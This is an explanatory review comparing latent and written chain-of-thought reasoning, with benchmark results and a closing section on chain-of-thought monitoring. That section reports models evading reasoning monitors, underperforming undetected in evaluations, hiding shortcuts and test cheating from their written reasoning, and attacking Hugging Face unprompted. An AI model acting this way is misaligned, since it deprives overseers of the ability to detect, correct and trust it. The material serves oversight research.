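In the *parity* task, the input is a list of $n$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them, whose positions the model has to discover. If $k$ is 4 and the numbers at those positions are −1, 1, −1 and −1, the answer is −1. A network of fixed depth can compute parity, so the difficulty lies in learning it. Knowing all but one of the $k$ numbers gives no clue to the answer, so a model that has found only some of the right positions gets no sign that it is getting closer. When $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, a model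 trained on the answers alone, with polynomially many examples and slightly inexact gradients, can't do appreciably better than guessing.

Written steps solve this by breaking the product into pairs. In the example, the first pair gives −1, the second gives 1, and multiplying these gives the answer. Each step involves only two numbers, so training can detect which two they are.

Huang and colleagues then remove the steps one level at a time. With $k = 16$, the full chain has 8 products of pairs, then 4 products of those, then 2, then the answer:

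1. In the first stage, the model sees the whole chain, and its first layer learns to multiply the right pairs.
2. In the second stage, blanks replace the 8 lowest products. The first layer already computes them, so the second layer can learn the next level from its hidden states.
3. The third and fourth stages blank out the next 4 products and then the next 2.

After $\log_2 k$ stages, the model gives the answer in one forward pass, with one layer for each level. The number of training examples per stage needs to grow only slightly faster than $n^2$. In an experiment with 30 numbers, 16 of them secret, a four-layer model reached 100 per cent accuracy. Its error jumped each time a level disappeared and then fell back to nearly zero. In the final model, attention at each layer focused on exactly the two numbers that each product needed.

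The proof relies heavily on features the designers built into the model. Fixed gates determine which layer works on which level. A special attention mask lets each product use only lower levels, and rounding the weights to whole numbers after every update prevents small errors from building up. An ordinary language model has none of these features and isn't given the division of a problem into levels. The result also covers only steps that fit into the model's layers.

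Outside such constructions, models sometimes learn what they are able to represent. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track shuffles of five objects. In their theory, the number of layers should grow with the logarithm of the number of shuffles. The trained models needed about 4.8 more layers each time the number of shuffles doubled, close to the 4 needed by the construction that uses the fewest layers.

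Reachability has been harder to learn fully. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped model trained on graph problems with routes of one to five links. The model also solved eight-link problems perfectly when it ran at least as many loops as there were links. At ten links its accuracy fell to chance, even though following each extra link only requires the same operation it had already repeated eight times.

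## Which approach gives better answers for the same cost?

Theorems about latent paths and written chains measure the number of steps, not the arithmetic, memory and waiting time involved in running a model. A latent method can produce a quarter as many tokens as a written one and still do just as much arithmetic. It can also easily outperform a written method that is needlessly wordy.

### What to hold equal

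A fair test of a latent and a written method uses the same base model for both, because the choice of base model can affect results more than the choice of method. Both methods should use the same training problems and solutions, and about the same amount of training computation. Training on the same number of examples can still take different amounts of computation, since Coconut needs an extra forward pass for every latent thought. Both methods should also get the same computation, or the same waiting time, for each answer.

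Counting tokens understates how much computation latent methods use. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 1.4 billion weights does about 2.8 billion operations per token. If it loops its whole stack of layers four times, as Ouro does, it does about 11.2 billion. Suppose this looped model answers in 100 tokens and an ordinary model of the same size answers in 400. The looped model uses 75 per cent fewer tokens, but both models run the stack 400 times and so do the same amount of arithmetic. If only half the layers loop four times, each token takes 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as much arithmetic as in a single pass.

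A method can also add a fair amount of arithmetic but very little delay if it supplies ready-made vectors all at once. A model has to generate its tokens one after another, but it can process hundreds of these vectors in parallel.

### Coconut and the other early designs

Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with written steps on GPT-2. Written steps gave better answers on GSM8K, while Coconut did better on ProsQA. Coconut used about a third as many tokens on both, even counting each latent thought as a token.

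One of their control models helps explain the reversal. It went through the same staged removal of written steps but had no continuous thoughts to replace them. It still solved 95.5 per cent of ProsQA, so the win there comes mostly from the staged training, as later studies also found. On GSM8K it solved only 21.6 per cent. Continuous thoughts added 12.5 percentage points, but that didn't make up for the missing written steps.

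Other groups have since trained Coconut on larger models. Wu and colleagues did so to test J-CoT, and *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* includes a similar baseline. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, also tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-level problems. (This is a different group from Zou, Xiong and Liu, who added noise to Coconut's thoughts.)

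| Test | Base model | Task | Written steps | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-2 | ProsQA | 77.5% | 97.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 81.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| *Geometric Latent Reasoning* | Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K, up to 1,024 steps | 38.9% | 5.7% |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 78.2% | 51.4% |

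The two worst results may come mostly from differences in training and tools rather than from continuous thoughts. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained without Coconut's stages, and Hao and colleagues had already found that Coconut fails without them. Zou and colleagues' text model learned to use tools such as a Python interpreter, which Coconut may not have had. Wu and colleagues followed the published training schedule, and their Coconut model scored within about a point of written steps.

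*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) independently timed CODI and other methods on one GPU, one question at a time. CODI kept 94 per cent of the accuracy of written reasoning and answered twice as fast. The paper's own method, FLaRe, which turns random noise into latent vectors in as few as two steps, kept 97 per cent and answered 3.9 times as fast as written reasoning. But on GSM8K, FLaRe's lead over KaVa, another latent method, shrank from 6.9 points at half a billion parameters to 2.6 points at one billion, and was close to zero at three billion.

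Soft Thinking, which needs no training, has brought smaller and less consistent gains. In tests reported in *Geometric Latent Reasoning*, it raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent with a limit of 2,048 steps, but barely changed its score on GSM8K. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that call for web searches and other tools, Zou and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 14.6 per cent with Soft Thinking and 20.4 per cent with ordinary written thinking.

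On GSM8K, Huginn's loops were a poor substitute for writing out a chain of thought. Ouro does better, though it writes a chain of thought as well as looping. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) compares it with ordinary Qwen3 models after all had reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. On four tests of science, general knowledge and programming, with at most 2,048 tokens per answer, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro averaged 64.8 per cent, Qwen3-1.7B 51.1 and Qwen3-4B 58.7. Judging by the number of weights, Ouro with four loops uses about 3.3 times as much compute per token as Qwen3-1.7B and 1.4 times as much as Qwen3-4B, so its lead over the larger model is more impressive. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping, because the models had different pretraining and Ouro's reinforcement learning used a method designed for loops.

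Loops and written reasoning can also work better together. *LoopCoder-v2* reports that a coding model did best with one extra loop, and that combining this loop with written reasoning improved its results by more than the sum of the gains from each alone.

J-CoT has had the most carefully matched comparison. Wu and colleagues started every method from one 8-billion-parameter model that they had already trained on worked solutions, and gave the written methods the same computation before the answer as the latent ones. Averaged over eight tests of mathematics, science and programming, the scores were:

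| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Coconut | 45.0% |
| Written chain of thought | 45.8% |
| CODI | 46.5% |
| J-CoT-Zero, without training of its own | 47.9% |
| J-CoT-Train | 50.2% |

J-CoT-Train beat the written chain on all eight tests, but some of the margins are tiny. Its 3.3-point lead on the AIME is one problem out of 30. The written chain also had to fit within a budget set by at most eight J-CoT cycles, so these scores don't show how it would have done with a larger budget.

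### Four designs from 2026

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, April 2026) showed that a model can save most of its tokens without using continuous vectors. The method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 initially meaningless tokens to the vocabulary, and the model writes up to 128 of them in place of a chain of thought. In training, the model reads a question, a written solution, a string of the new tokens and the answer. A mask stops the answer from attending to the written solution, so the solution can influence the answer only through the new tokens. The model then learns to generate such strings from the question alone. After three rounds of this training, reinforcement learning improves the strings, which is possible because the model can sample them like words.

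With this method, Qwen3-8B solved 90.8 per cent of MATH-500 using 144 tokens per problem. The same model trained to write out its reasoning solved 92.6 per cent using 1,671. But Ramji and colleagues also tested a simpler method that gradually deletes the written steps without replacing them. It solved 88.6 per cent using 169 tokens, slightly better than the method with made-up tokens did before reinforcement learning. So most of the reduction in tokens on MATH-500 doesn't depend on the made-up tokens.

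On the harder 2025 AIME, the model scored 24.4 per cent using 3,438 tokens, while written reasoning scored 25.6 per cent using 9,343. At most 128 of the 3,438 were made-up tokens, so most of the model's visible output on these problems was still ordinary text.

Geometric Latent Reasoning followed in June. It adds one linear layer, $g$, which predicts how far to move from one input vector to the next:

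$$\hat{e}_i = \hat{e}_{i-1} + g(h_{i-1})$$

Here $h_{i-1}$ is the model's final hidden state. During training, $g$ learns to match the displacement between the embeddings of neighbouring tokens in a written solution. When answering, the model takes a fixed number of these steps, often ten, and then resumes writing.

With a limit of 1,024 steps, Qwen3-1.7B solved 53.6 per cent of MATH-500 by reasoning in latent space. The same model trained to write its reasoning solved 9.6 per cent, mostly because it reached the limit before finishing. Doubling the limit changed the scores to 54.4 and 44.2 per cent, and at 4,096 steps the written version caught up and often scored higher. Besides using fewer tokens, latent reasoning cut median waiting time from 45.7 to 8.6 seconds and estimated arithmetic by 74 per cent.

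*Geometric Latent Reasoning* reports a control experiment in which the model took ten latent steps but the vector never moved. The model solved 76.0 per cent of a mixed set of problems, compared with 72.3 per cent with the learned steps, a difference within the margin of error. But its median solution was 948 steps long instead of 184. This suggests that the saving comes from the learned movement, which made solutions much shorter without making them more accurate. In one example, the model took 80 latent steps and then still wrote out a complete solution. The latent steps may partly work by prompting the model to be brief, so a model trained to write concise solutions would be a stronger baseline than one trained on long ones.

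HybridAgent, which Zou and colleagues published in October, alternates between latent thinking and text. The model writes a marker to enter latent mode, and a small added network then converts each final hidden state into the next input. When the converted vector is closest to the embedding of an exit marker, the model returns to text. It always writes tool calls, such as web searches or Python programs, in text. Between calls it keeps its latent thoughts in memory because it couldn't rebuild them from the text.

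The 14-billion-parameter version of HybridAgent scored 88.2 per cent on MATH-500, against 87.4 for the best text agent, and 43.3 against 42.1 on the 2025 AIME. Both leads are well within the margin of error. The lead was larger on WebWalker, which requires finding information by navigating websites, at 49.5 to 40.5 per cent. Across model sizes, HybridAgent answered 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as text agents.

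Zou and colleagues also replaced the latent thoughts during runs on MATH-500. Using thoughts from a different problem lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 48.6 per cent, so their content matters. But replacing each thought with the embedding of the nearest ordinary token lowered accuracy only to 87.2 per cent. Training had pushed every thought towards the embedding of the token it replaced, so the thoughts were apparently close to text that the model doesn't write out. HybridAgent's success is therefore better evidence that terse reasoning works than that vectors carry information words can't.

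*Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops step-by-step latent reasoning. A separate network with 0.6 billion parameters takes the main model's hidden states for the question and produces 256 vectors in a single pass. The main model, which stays unchanged, uses these vectors to write its answer. The separate network trains first on correct answers and then by reinforcement learning.

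Their motivation came from an experiment in which they removed half the tokens at random from a model's chains of thought on MATH-500. The model's accuracy fell only from 92.8 to 90.6 per cent. This shows that a finished chain contains more tokens than the model needs to read, but not that the model could have reached the answer by writing half as many. A long chain often states its result more than once, so the result may well remain after the deletions.

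On MATH-500 problems with Qwen3-1.7B, the latent method took 11.8 seconds per question, compared with 71.1 seconds for written thinking and 14.6 for the model's non-thinking mode. At the measured speeds, the latent method wrote about 600 tokens per answer and the non-thinking mode about 700, so both could include plenty of written working.

### What happens when the written method gets more room

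Jiang and colleagues also varied the token limit for Qwen3-8B's written thinking.

| Method | Token limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 1,024 | 73.9% | 77.1% | 46.2% | 56.4% |
| 256 latent vectors | 1,024 | 91.0% | 78.2% | 44.4% | 59.6% |
| Written thinking | 1,024 | 90.5% | 71.3% | 40.2% | 56.0% |
| Written thinking | 2,048 | 90.5% | 83.5% | 48.2% | 62.6% |
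| Written thinking | 4,096 | 91.0% | 90.1% | 56.8% | 69.6% |

The latent method gives better answers than written reasoning at the lowest limit, but worse ones at the next limit up. On GSM8K, writing more barely improves accuracy, so the latent method reaches the same accuracy with less computation. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the latent method is less accurate than answering without reasoning, while longer written reasoning keeps improving accuracy. Geometric Latent Reasoning shows the same crossover at a somewhat higher limit.

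The better approach depends on the budget and the task. Latent methods do best on short arithmetic and puzzles like ProsQA, and when time is limited, while written reasoning does best on long mathematics and hard science. A mixture of the two works better for tasks with tools, since a search query has to be in words. Latent reasoning may suit narrow, repetitive jobs particularly well. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system, intended for production, in which 10 latent tokens replace about 2,840 written ones with almost no change in quality.

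Most of these tests don't include search as a comparison. Jiang and colleagues' method could produce six answers and take a vote in the time Qwen3-1.7B takes to write one, but they report only how often at least one of four attempts is right, which is useful only if something can identify the right one. Wu and colleagues included neither majority voting nor checkers. Zou and colleagues gave HybridAgent and a text agent up to 64 attempts at 100 hard questions. HybridAgent gained more from the extra attempts, but they also counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. The closest to a matched test is the earlier experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, in which searching for a direction in latent space beat a search over text that used slightly more tokens, though the model still wrote out its reasoning.

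### Why written reasoning still dominates

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has produced the largest gains in reasoning, and it is simplest to apply to text, because continuous thoughts have no probabilities to adjust. Zou and colleagues get around this by applying the updates only at written tokens and replaying the recorded latent vectors unchanged. Looped models do produce tokens, but the reward normally applies only to the prediction after the last loop. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* spreads the reward over the predictions after every loop. On GPQA, the larger Ouro model scored 18.7 points higher with this method than with the usual one, although Ouro's developers had got no improvement from reinforcement learning. The obstacle therefore seems to be an engineering problem that can be solved.

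Written chains are also easier to sample, since latent methods need added noise or a return to discrete tokens, as in Abstract Chain-of-Thought. The software that serves models is also built for text, so Zou and colleagues had to extend it before HybridAgent could move between text, vectors and tools over several turns.

Written reasoning's greatest advantage is probably that it keeps working on very long problems. DeepSeek's R1-Zero kept improving as its chains of thought grew longer. Geometric Latent Reasoning, by contrast, lost accuracy when it took 80 or 100 latent steps in a row, probably because small errors built up with no written token to correct them. Doubling Jiang and colleagues' latent vectors to 512 lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average score and raised Qwen3-8B's by only a third of a point. Ramji and colleagues also expect that short strings of made-up tokens may not be enough for long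 problems.

J-CoT is a partial exception. Raising its limit from 4 cycles to 16 improved a 405-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 45.0 to 63.4 per cent, a larger gain than in smaller models. This model is by far the largest in these tests, most of which used models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. But the scaling test compared J-CoT only with itself, and 63.4 per cent is well below what Qwen3-8B achieves with better training and a few thousand written tokens.

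Developers of frontier models rarely disclose how they build them, so little is publicly known about latent reasoning in these models. If the unconfirmed reports that GPT-6 Astra loops its layers are right, the leading use of latent reasoning is to do more computation between written tokens while the model still writes out a chain of thought.

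## What oversight loses when the steps are not written

AI companies read their models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and they have less to read when a model does more of its work between written tokens. This is why the reports about GPT-6 Astra's looped layers alarmed safety researchers.

Usually another language model reads most of the chains of thought and alerts people to suspicious cases. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that the models' chains of thought were one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

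This kind of monitoring depends on how companies train their models. Pachocki says that OpenAI rewards the outcome of a chain of thought but tries not to grade the chain itself, so training creates no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. The company also hid its first reasoning model's chains from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the chains look good.

None of this helps with reasoning that is never written out. Researchers call it *neuralese*. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes it as thinking in a form that people can't reliably understand or monitor. Coconut's continuous thoughts are a clear example. But every transformer does some unreadable computation in each forward pass, so the practical issue is how much reasoning a model can do before it has to produce text.

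### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. An anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the filler-token tests on Claude Opus 4.5, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

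Several of the experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and he and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the recurrence to keep the reasoning legible. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

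A factor of two is small compared with what a long series of continuous thoughts could add. Sheffield and colleagues intended their measure of serial depth to distinguish today's written reasoning from especially worrying changes in architecture. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down intermediate results when a chain of dependent steps is long enough. But serial depth is only an upper limit, and GPT-4 may have used little of it. A better-trained model could do far more with the same number of layers.

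OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text and suggested that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

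OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned, meaning it more often did what its developers intended. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is reassuring only if the flags are equally reliable for both models. If they rely partly on the chain of thought, some of the difference could arise because Astra's chain of thought reveals less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

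OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In some tests, the new model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to its system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

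### Architecture or general capability

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for three reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

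*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater capability explains a large part of the decline, but argues that the decline is too large for capability to explain all of it. It suggests another possible cause: the training data may now contain many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. It also argues that OpenAI's explanation would be extremely bad news if correct, because monitoring would then get worse with every more capable model, whatever its design.

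In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave some support to both sides. The study, with Pachocki as a senior author, tracked two indirect measures. One is no-CoT capability, or what a model can solve without writing any intermediate text. The other is how well a model can control the content of its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control. No-CoT capability rises with some changes in architecture, and also as a model's *perplexity* falls during pretraining:

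$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. One likely reason for the link with no-CoT capability is that text often states a result without the working. To predict the number after "the total comes to", a model has to calculate it within one forward pass.

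OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that as models become more intelligent, their chains of thought will become harder to monitor. Reducing perplexity is the basic aim of pretraining, so a company can't avoid this effect just by using an ordinary transformer. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress for all developers. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT capability, as OpenAI has done.

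Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of loops directly. (This Wang is not the one who proposed the three hypotheses.) They gave Ouro models questions with a hint, and had another language model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged using it. A model may solve some questions without the hint, so they first estimated the smallest share of correct answers that the hint must account for:

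$$R = \frac{P(\text{correct with hint}) - P(\text{correct without})}{P(\text{correct with hint})}, \qquad \text{score} = \min\Big(\frac{\text{share of correct answers flagged}}{R},\; 1\Big)$$

If a model is right 80 per cent of the time with the hint and 40 per cent without, $R$ is 0.5. If a monitor detects use of the hint in 30 per cent of the correct answers, the score is 0.6.

When the prompt told the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro to conceal the hint, going from four loops to eight lowered its score from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic questions and from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science questions. The model remained about as accurate on most tasks, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the drops. On five of the eight sets of questions, however, extra loops made little difference. Looped models also weren't systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although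 the two kinds of model were also trained differently.

The experiment shows that extra loops can reduce what a monitor learns, at least in a small model instructed to conceal something. But Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, so some of the effect may come from running it with a number of loops it wasn't trained on. A better test would be to train the same model with and without loops until both versions reached the same perplexity, then compare how much each could do without writing out its steps. Without that comparison for Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the decline comes from its architecture.

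### How much Astra can do without writing

Researchers often express no-CoT capability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes and finds that horizons have doubled roughly every year since 2019. It suggests that companies should track this figure, because a model can do at least that much thinking without a monitor seeing it.

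The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes using only mathematics problems, where contamination is a particular concern. If Astra's training data included some of the problems, the model could recall their answers, and the estimate would be too high.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, from a wider range of tasks. The researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 by the end of the decade. The new estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail ten imaginary tests, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours. The researchers added these because Astra got at least 98 per cent of the answers right on 10 of the 37 real tests, which were therefore too easy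 to show where it starts to fail. The addition lowered the central estimate on the short-answer tests from 150 minutes to 19. One commenter objected that the data show only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

The scores on individual tests are better evidence, because they don't depend on this assumption.

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
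| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Many of the largest gains are on tasks that need several steps in sequence, as expected if Astra has more serial depth. But better pretraining could produce the same pattern, and the gain on sudoku was small.

These results weaken one argument for relying on written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect the most severe harms to require sophisticated planning, which a model would have to write out. The argument holds only while such plans take more steps than a model can manage silently. Commenters on the Astra estimate disagree about how close models are to planning that much silently. One thinks even an hour is too little for real long-term planning if companies monitor their models competently. Another points out that a model on a long task can reason silently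 many times.

### Penalising what a model writes

Text can also become less informative when a model has no extra capacity for silent reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The drop in mentions was therefore not a reliable measure of whether the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

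Anyone who judged the run by its chains of thought would have concluded that the model was behaving much better than it was. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The effect isn't inevitable. OpenAI also accidentally graded the chains of thought of some models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no clear reduction in monitorability. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to damage monitorability. The two cases may differ in how strong the pressure was or how directly it targeted the mention of misbehaviour.

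### Reading hidden states and improving the text

Written reasoning has always been an incomplete record of what a model computes. Experiments with hints had shown that models can leave out things that influence their answers, and Korbak and colleagues accepted from the start that monitoring chains of thought would miss some misbehaviour. On the latent-path view, even an ordinary model's text is only a partial report. A monitor can still catch a great deal from it, so the gaps are a reason to use other methods of oversight alongside monitoring the text.

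Developers can look for unwritten steps in a model's hidden states, all of which they can record. Researchers have already decoded intermediate results from the latent thoughts of Coconut and CODI, and Anthropic has changed Claude's answers by swapping concepts identified in its hidden states. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The company is starting to use such translations as the basis for monitoring deployed models, though the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

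A translation is also difficult to check. If a tool describes a hidden state as "planning to delete the file", nobody has a correct description to compare it with. The most direct test is to change the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. A chain of thought can mislead too, but its words are the model's own output, and later steps may depend on them. Pachocki hopes to train monitors with direct access to a model's internals as well as its text.

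Another approach is to train models to write more informative chains of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* does this without telling the model what a monitor is looking for. The training program samples $n$ chains of thought $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the same prompt $x$, each followed by an output. It then rewards a chain $z_i$ if its output $o_i$ is more probable after that chain than after the others:

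$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. If the answer were equally probable after every chain, the reward would be zero. A further constraint limits changes in which outputs follow a given chain, which discourages the model from giving its words private meanings.

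In one experiment, training for brevity had made GPT-OSS 120B's chains of thought less complete and less clear. The new training recovered 56.3 per cent of that loss on graduate-level science questions and kept 80.2 per cent of the token savings. In another experiment, a small model had learned to write code that cheated on its tests and to hide this in its reasoning. After the new training, a monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the cheating, up from 1.4 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent.

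The monitor still missed most of the cheating. The reward also measures how well the text predicts the output, so a chain that only stated the answer could score highly without explaining how the model reached it. This matters more as models do more of their reasoning in hidden states, because a model that has already worked out its answer can state it and leave out the reasoning.
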